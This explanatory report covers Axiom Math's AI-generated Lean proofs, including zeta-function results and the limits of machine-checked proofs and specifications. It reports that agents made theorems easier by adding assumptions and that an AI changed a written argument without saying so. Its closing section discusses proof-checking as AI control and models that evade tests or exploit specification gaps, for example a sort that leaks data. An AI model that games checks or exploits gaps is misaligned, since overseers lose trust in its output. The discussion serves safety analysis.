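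### Zeta functions of number fields

Axiom's most ambitious results concern the Riemann hypothesis and its generalizations. The Riemann zeta function is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, extended to complex values of s. The points where it equals zero determine how evenly the primes are spread. The important zeros lie in a strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the middle line, where the real part is 1/2. A zero further to the right would make the primes less evenly spread.

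In *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026) describes increasingly general versions of the Riemann hypothesis. The generalized hypothesis replaces the 1 in each fraction 1/nˢ with a value from a repeating pattern called a Dirichlet character. The extended hypothesis covers every number field. A number field consists of the rational numbers, a root of some polynomial, and everything that arithmetic can make from them. For example, all numbers a + b√2 with a and b rational form a number field. Each field has its own version of the zeta function, called a Dedekind zeta function.

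Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros near the right edge of the strip only in a region that gets thinner higher up. On 12 October, in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner (2026) ruled them out in a band of fixed width, 1/6000, for every number field. They followed the strategy of a recent paper on Artin's primitive root conjecture that had obtained a band of width one millionth for certain fields. AxiomProver generated the proofs and the Lean code. The hardest part was formalizing work by Kazhdan and Patterson, which the argument needed in order to cover all number fields.

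A revision widened the band to 1/32. Cook (2026) reports in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* that another paper, first posted on 20 October, gives a band of about 1/8.

By Axiom Math's account, the Fields medalist Manjul Bhargava applied the band to Artin's conjecture the next day. A number is a primitive root for a prime if its powers leave every nonzero remainder when divided by that prime. For example, 10 is a primitive root for 7 because its powers leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Bhargava showed that every whole number except −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root for a positive proportion of primes.

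On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge expected the method to prove the extended hypothesis too, given more time. Nine days later, Axiom posted *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), which partly confirmed that expectation.

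A field is totally real if all the roots of its polynomial are real. The generalized hypothesis already settles simple cases like a + b√2, because their zeta functions are products of the functions it covers. Axiom's theorem adds harder cases, such as the field generated by a root of x³ − 4x + 1, which has three real roots. It also covers CM fields, which extend a totally real field by a suitable square root, as i = √−1 extends the rational numbers. It doesn't cover the field generated by the cube root of 2, because the other two roots of x³ − 2 are not real. The classical route to Artin's full conjecture needs fields like this one, which the theorem doesn't cover.

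The proof bounds one determinant from above and below. The main terms of the two bounds agree, and the remaining estimate limits how far a certain sum over primes can go in one direction. Roughly, a theorem of Edmund Landau shows that a zero to the right of the middle line would push the sum past that limit. Cureton and Thorner's band replaces the older, thinner zero-free region throughout.

Axiom assumed three theorems from the literature rather than proving them again. The averaged Colmez formula determines the size of the main term, and two theorems concerning the Brumer–Stark conjecture control the error. Lean checked that the result follows from these three theorems, whereas Alpöge and Claude formalized their own proof without assumptions. At the start of December 2026, Axiom's publication list included no version of the extended result that avoids assuming the three theorems.

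Hexagon, the preprint site that hosts the paper, labels the text as a mix of human-written and AI-generated, and the level of human understanding as "some parts". Cureton and Thorner's first version has the same labels. In the earlier papers, people could usually explain the whole argument once AxiomProver had found it, but they can't yet explain all of this proof, even though it has been checked.

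### Does a specialist keep an advantage?

Harmonic is Axiom's closest rival. It has a similar valuation, and its system, Aristotle, also writes proofs in Lean. At the 2025 Olympiad, before Axiom had any software, Aristotle solved five of the six problems. General models are a greater threat to both companies. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. In July Fortune reported that Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 had solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when polynomial maps can be reversed.

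Lean is no longer a speciality of small companies. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, with the code in its public repository, *fermats-last-theorem*. Dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Axiom's classification of finite simple groups took 24 days and had 31 named human contributors. The projects differ too much in size for these figures to show which system is better, but they show that a general AI developer can do the same kind of work.

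Axiom's best claim to an advantage is in formalization, where it leads the leaderboard and has built what it describes as the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics, based on the Stacks Project. General models have produced more important discoveries, and the extended Riemann paper depends on a method that one of them helped to find. Axiom can still benefit from their progress if it extends and formalizes new methods quickly, as it did in November, but that position is less secure than having the strongest mathematical model.

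### The Fields medalists' objection

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes Tao as excited by the technology, and his fellow medalist Akshay Venkatesh as worried that mathematicians could lose direct experience of understanding. In a harsher criticism quoted by Fortune, Michael Harris of Columbia University said that the AI industry treats understanding as commercially worthless.

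The medalists' complaint partly applies to Axiom's early papers, because they describe open problems as test cases for AxiomProver. But the problems were mostly small, and people wrote up the answers for other mathematicians. Ono told Axios in May that Axiom was "focused on producing journal mathematics", with readable proofs alongside the Lean versions. He called OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem exciting and Axiom's approach "complementary, but different."

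The extended Riemann paper fits that description less well. It lists only Axiom Math, not individual contributors, and according to its own label, people understand only part of it. The medalists' objection to this paper would be much weaker if Axiom's mathematicians later explained the proof, as they did for regular primes.

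## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee, in mathematics and in software?

Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four criteria from a post published nine days earlier on Xena, the blog of Kevin Buzzard's project to teach mathematicians Lean: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Code that compiles can still fail any of the other three criteria.

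### Getting the statement right

The Xena post gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. A statement that is accidentally too easy is worse. For example, Lean would accept a short proof of any claim about the natural numbers below 0, since there aren't any.

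Catching such mistakes takes someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics. Experts had already checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because it is part of Mathlib. Other famous problems are harder to state in Lean. A proposed version of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

Axiom's classification of finite simple groups has the same difficulty. The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and it calls Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If Axiom had defined the Monster wrongly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, and the agents could not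 have proved the list complete. But an entry that was too broad would leave the theorem true but weaker, and if every simple group satisfied that entry, the theorem would be trivial. Someone has to read the definitions to rule this out, and 5,600 lines is a manageable amount for a few group theorists.

Sometimes the Lean statement is fine but the accompanying text claims more than the code proves. Of the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a small website found the same problem in its own work. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files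 proved. Kernels can't catch this problem because they check only the Lean code, not the text around it.

A correct Lean theorem also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding some Lean proof of a theorem from faithfully translating an argument that a person or an AI has written. An AI system can find a Lean proof by changing the written argument without saying so. They report that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't estimate how often translations go wrong.

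People usually write the text of Axiom's papers after AxiomProver has found the proof. The appendix to *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* warns that the Lean proofs may not resemble the paper's narrative. Readers can rely on Lean for the theorem, but a referee still has to check the explanation.

### Repeating the build

Compiling is the simplest of the four criteria, but AI-written proofs have become so large that it can take a lot of computing power. The Xena post describes a review of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, done at Anthropic's request. The reviewer's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean code can also run other commands while it compiles, and could in theory delete the user's files, so the reviewer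 compiled it inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer.

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines within about a day, and they all obtained the same exported proof. Axiom's classification is more than three times as long, which limits how many outsiders can repeat the build, though fame helps attract people to try.

A build can also succeed without checking the main theorem if it leaves out the file that contains it, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to check that the build includes that file. Authors must also record which version of Lean they used, since new versions come out every month. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling under the latest release.

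### Finding hidden assumptions

Lean lets users add their own axioms, including false ones:

```lean
axiom shortcut : ∀ n : Nat, n = n + 1

theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := shortcut 1
```

Lean accepts this theorem because 1 = 2 does follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms one_eq_two` reveals this dependence by listing `shortcut`. An ordinary proof should depend on at most three standard axioms. `propext` treats logically equivalent statements as equal, `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as one, and `Classical.choice` lets them pick an element from a collection without giving a rule for picking it. The list also shows whether a proof contains `sorry` or depends on a lemma that does.

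Axiom's proof of the 246 bound on prime gaps deliberately assumes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which describes how evenly primes spread among the possible remainders on division. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, lists this as its only assumption. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1960s, so assuming it is much safer than assuming the unproved abc conjecture, as Axiom's result on the tau function does.

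Even a safe assumption adds risk, because somebody has to state it in Lean. A version slightly stronger than the real theorem might be false, and Lean can derive anything from a false assumption. Rute (2025) told the Lean community that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, though he could accept one that isolates an important earlier result too hard to formalize. The three theorems that Axiom assumed for the extended Riemann hypothesis probably meet that standard, but specialists need to compare the Lean versions with the originals. If an author writes an assumption into the theorem, as in "if abc holds, then...", `#print axioms` doesn't list it, and readers have to find it in the statement.

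The third criterion also requires the proved theorem to be exactly the intended one, with no definitions changed. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

AXLE makes the same kind of comparison for Axiom's papers. According to *AXLE* (2026), the service doesn't recheck everything from scratch, because that would be too slow at scale. It assumes that each result reached Lean through the normal, checked route, so a file written to bypass that route could pass. The paper names stronger tools, including Comparator and SafeVerify. AXLE is adequate against honest mistakes, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones. Axiom's most important results therefore also need a stronger tool.

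### When the checker is wrong

The last criterion depends on the kernel, a program that can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it even though it was false. IEEE Spectrum mentioned such a case in its August report on Axiom's prime-gap proof. According to AInauten's *AI Used to Verify Toughest Mathematics Proof Yet*, a bug had let a false, AI-generated proof pass, so a formal check is not a full guarantee.

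*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), attributes the failure to a missing check in the kernel's code, not to a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a clear report of the bug. An independent checker called nanoda had also accepted the false proof, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed.

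Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against the idea of second checkers. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. De Moura replied that the false proof had needed two different bugs at once, and that up-to-date checkers would have stopped it. Better evidence for his side came soon after, when an OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the system found.

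Since then, Lean's developers have added checkers that come with their own proofs. The first, con-leche, has a proof that anything it accepts is consistent if standard set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote both the checker and the proof. The proof also addresses doubts about Lean's logic, which differs from the set theory most mathematicians learn. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites an older reason for confidence, Benjamin Werner's 1997 paper showing how to translate between set theory and a logic close to Lean's.

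Alpöge's proof passed Lean's official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. Errors in Axiom's results are therefore more likely to come from a badly stated definition or assumption than from a faulty kernel.

### From theorems to programs

The case Axiom's backers made for software in March 2026 depends on the same kind of proof. SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M* (2026) describes "mathematical certainty" that an AI-written function will always return the correct answer. Matt Kraning and C.C. Gong of Menlo Ventures said that Axiom eliminates the risk of wrong outputs and unforeseen security holes. A proof can provide certainty only about properties someone has written into the specification, the precise statement of what the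 program must do.

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and its specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. This program meets it:

```lean
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem states that every number in the output is less than or equal to every later one. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so Lean accepts the proof.

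The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. If the input is 3, 1, 3 and the output is 1, 3, every number in one list appears in the other, but the program has lost a 3. The usual solution is to require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which in Lean is `(emptySort xs).Perm xs`. Nobody can prove this for `emptySort`, because an empty list is not a rearrangement of 3, 1, 3. For whole numbers, the two requirements together allow only one output for each input.

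A specification for sorting doesn't determine how the program works. A program that tries every order until it finds the sorted one meets the specification, even though it might have to try about 2.4 quintillion orders for a list of 20 different numbers. A program that sends a copy of the list to someone else while it sorts can meet it too. Engineers can add requirements for speed and privacy, but only the ones they think of. So a proof can't eliminate security holes that "no one anticipated" unless a broader requirement happens to exclude them, although Kraning and Gong promised that it would.

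An AI system therefore also has to learn to write good specifications. *VeriBench*, a benchmark for coding agents from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, compares Lean files by how much of the intended behaviour they capture as well as by whether they compile. *Verina* (2025), another benchmark, uses 189 programming challenges to test whether models can write code, specify it and prove that it meets the specification.

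*Aristotle Learns to Code*, from Axiom's rival Harmonic, reports a score of 96.8% on the second benchmark. Axiom does not seem to have published a comparable score, released a product for verifying ordinary software, or named a customer for one. The toolbox on its website lists AXLE and Axplorer, both for mathematics. Axiom's skill at proving theorems may well carry over to code, as the company expects, but Harmonic has better public evidence that its own system's skill does.

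Con-leche is the most persuasive example of AI-written, verified software here, and it came from Claude, a general model. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, so verified code need not be slow. But its proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, which could have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share a bug. A bank that wanted this level of assurance would also have to consider its compilers.

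### A test in economics

Axiom has also tried its method outside pure mathematics, in a project called EconLib. The project's best-known case is Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on agreement. Suppose Ann and Bob start with the same beliefs and then see different evidence. If their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, the probabilities must be equal.

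The proof starts with all the situations that Ann and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. Ann's private evidence divides these situations into groups. If her probability is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group, say 60%, so it is also 60% over all the situations together. The same reasoning applies to Bob, and since they started with the same beliefs, the overall figure is the same for both.

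*Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that AI has fixed a gap in the proof of a well-known economic theorem. Scott Kominers, an economist at Harvard Business School, had taught the theorem dozens of times. Other parts of economic theory may benefit from similar checking, since teachers overlooked this gap for so long. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma et al., 2026) describes a Lean library for game theory, market design and voting that is separate from Axiom's work. Brian Albrecht, an economist with no ties to Axiom, already uses Lean in his work on antitrust law, according to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*.

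The limits of a proof are easier to see in economics than in pure mathematics. Lean can confirm that Aumann's conclusion follows from his assumptions, but not that real people start with the same beliefs. In an antitrust case, it could confirm that a merger raises prices in a given model, but the two sides would still argue over whether the model fits the market.

### Can proofs make AI safe?

Verified AI may also offer a way to trust systems that nobody can interpret. If every output comes with a checked proof, users don't need to know how the system found it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that people already use neural networks that no one can explain, for example to play chess or to tell cats from dogs. People trust these networks because the networks have performed well so far. A proof is a better reason for trust because it covers every input the specification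 allows, including those that nobody has tried.

Some AI safety researchers would apply this idea to all powerful AI systems, an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI". People would specify which outcomes are unacceptable and build a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system can affect. Before acting, the system would have to prove that its plan avoids those outcomes in the model. A simple, trusted checker would block any plan without a valid proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program could control a far more capable one. By contrast, ordinary testing covers only some situations, and a capable system might behave well only when it recognizes a test.

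One objection is that a proof covers a model's output, not its aims. A correct sorting program is no evidence that the model will write the next program honestly. Supporters can reply that the model's aims don't matter as long as the checker examines everything the model does. This reply is convincing in mathematics if people build the proof in a sandbox and check the statement themselves, because a valid proof is still valid when it comes from a hostile system.

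It is less convincing when the specification leaves the model some freedom. During Axiom's simple-groups project, agents made hard theorems easier by adding assumptions, without any sign of a harmful aim. A model with a harmful aim could look for gaps deliberately, and could write a program that sorts perfectly but also leaks the data. A more capable model would be better at finding gaps that the people who wrote the specification had missed.

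The other objection is that many harms have no agreed specification. For example, nobody has a mathematical definition of manipulative advice that most people would accept. Even where a limit is easy to write down, it may be wrong. Engineers could prove that an insulin pump never delivers more than a set dose in an hour, but doctors would still have to judge whether that dose is safe for a particular patient.

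Supporters can answer that partial specifications are still useful. The pump's limit rules out a class of software failures, even if a doctor has to choose the number. People can also restrict what a system may do without defining harm, for example by requiring proof that a program never opens a network connection or writes outside its own memory. Partial specifications work well for chips, banking software and other systems with clear boundaries, which are the market Axiom wants. They are much less useful for an AI assistant that advises millions of people, because the harm it could do depends on what those people believe and how they act on its advice.
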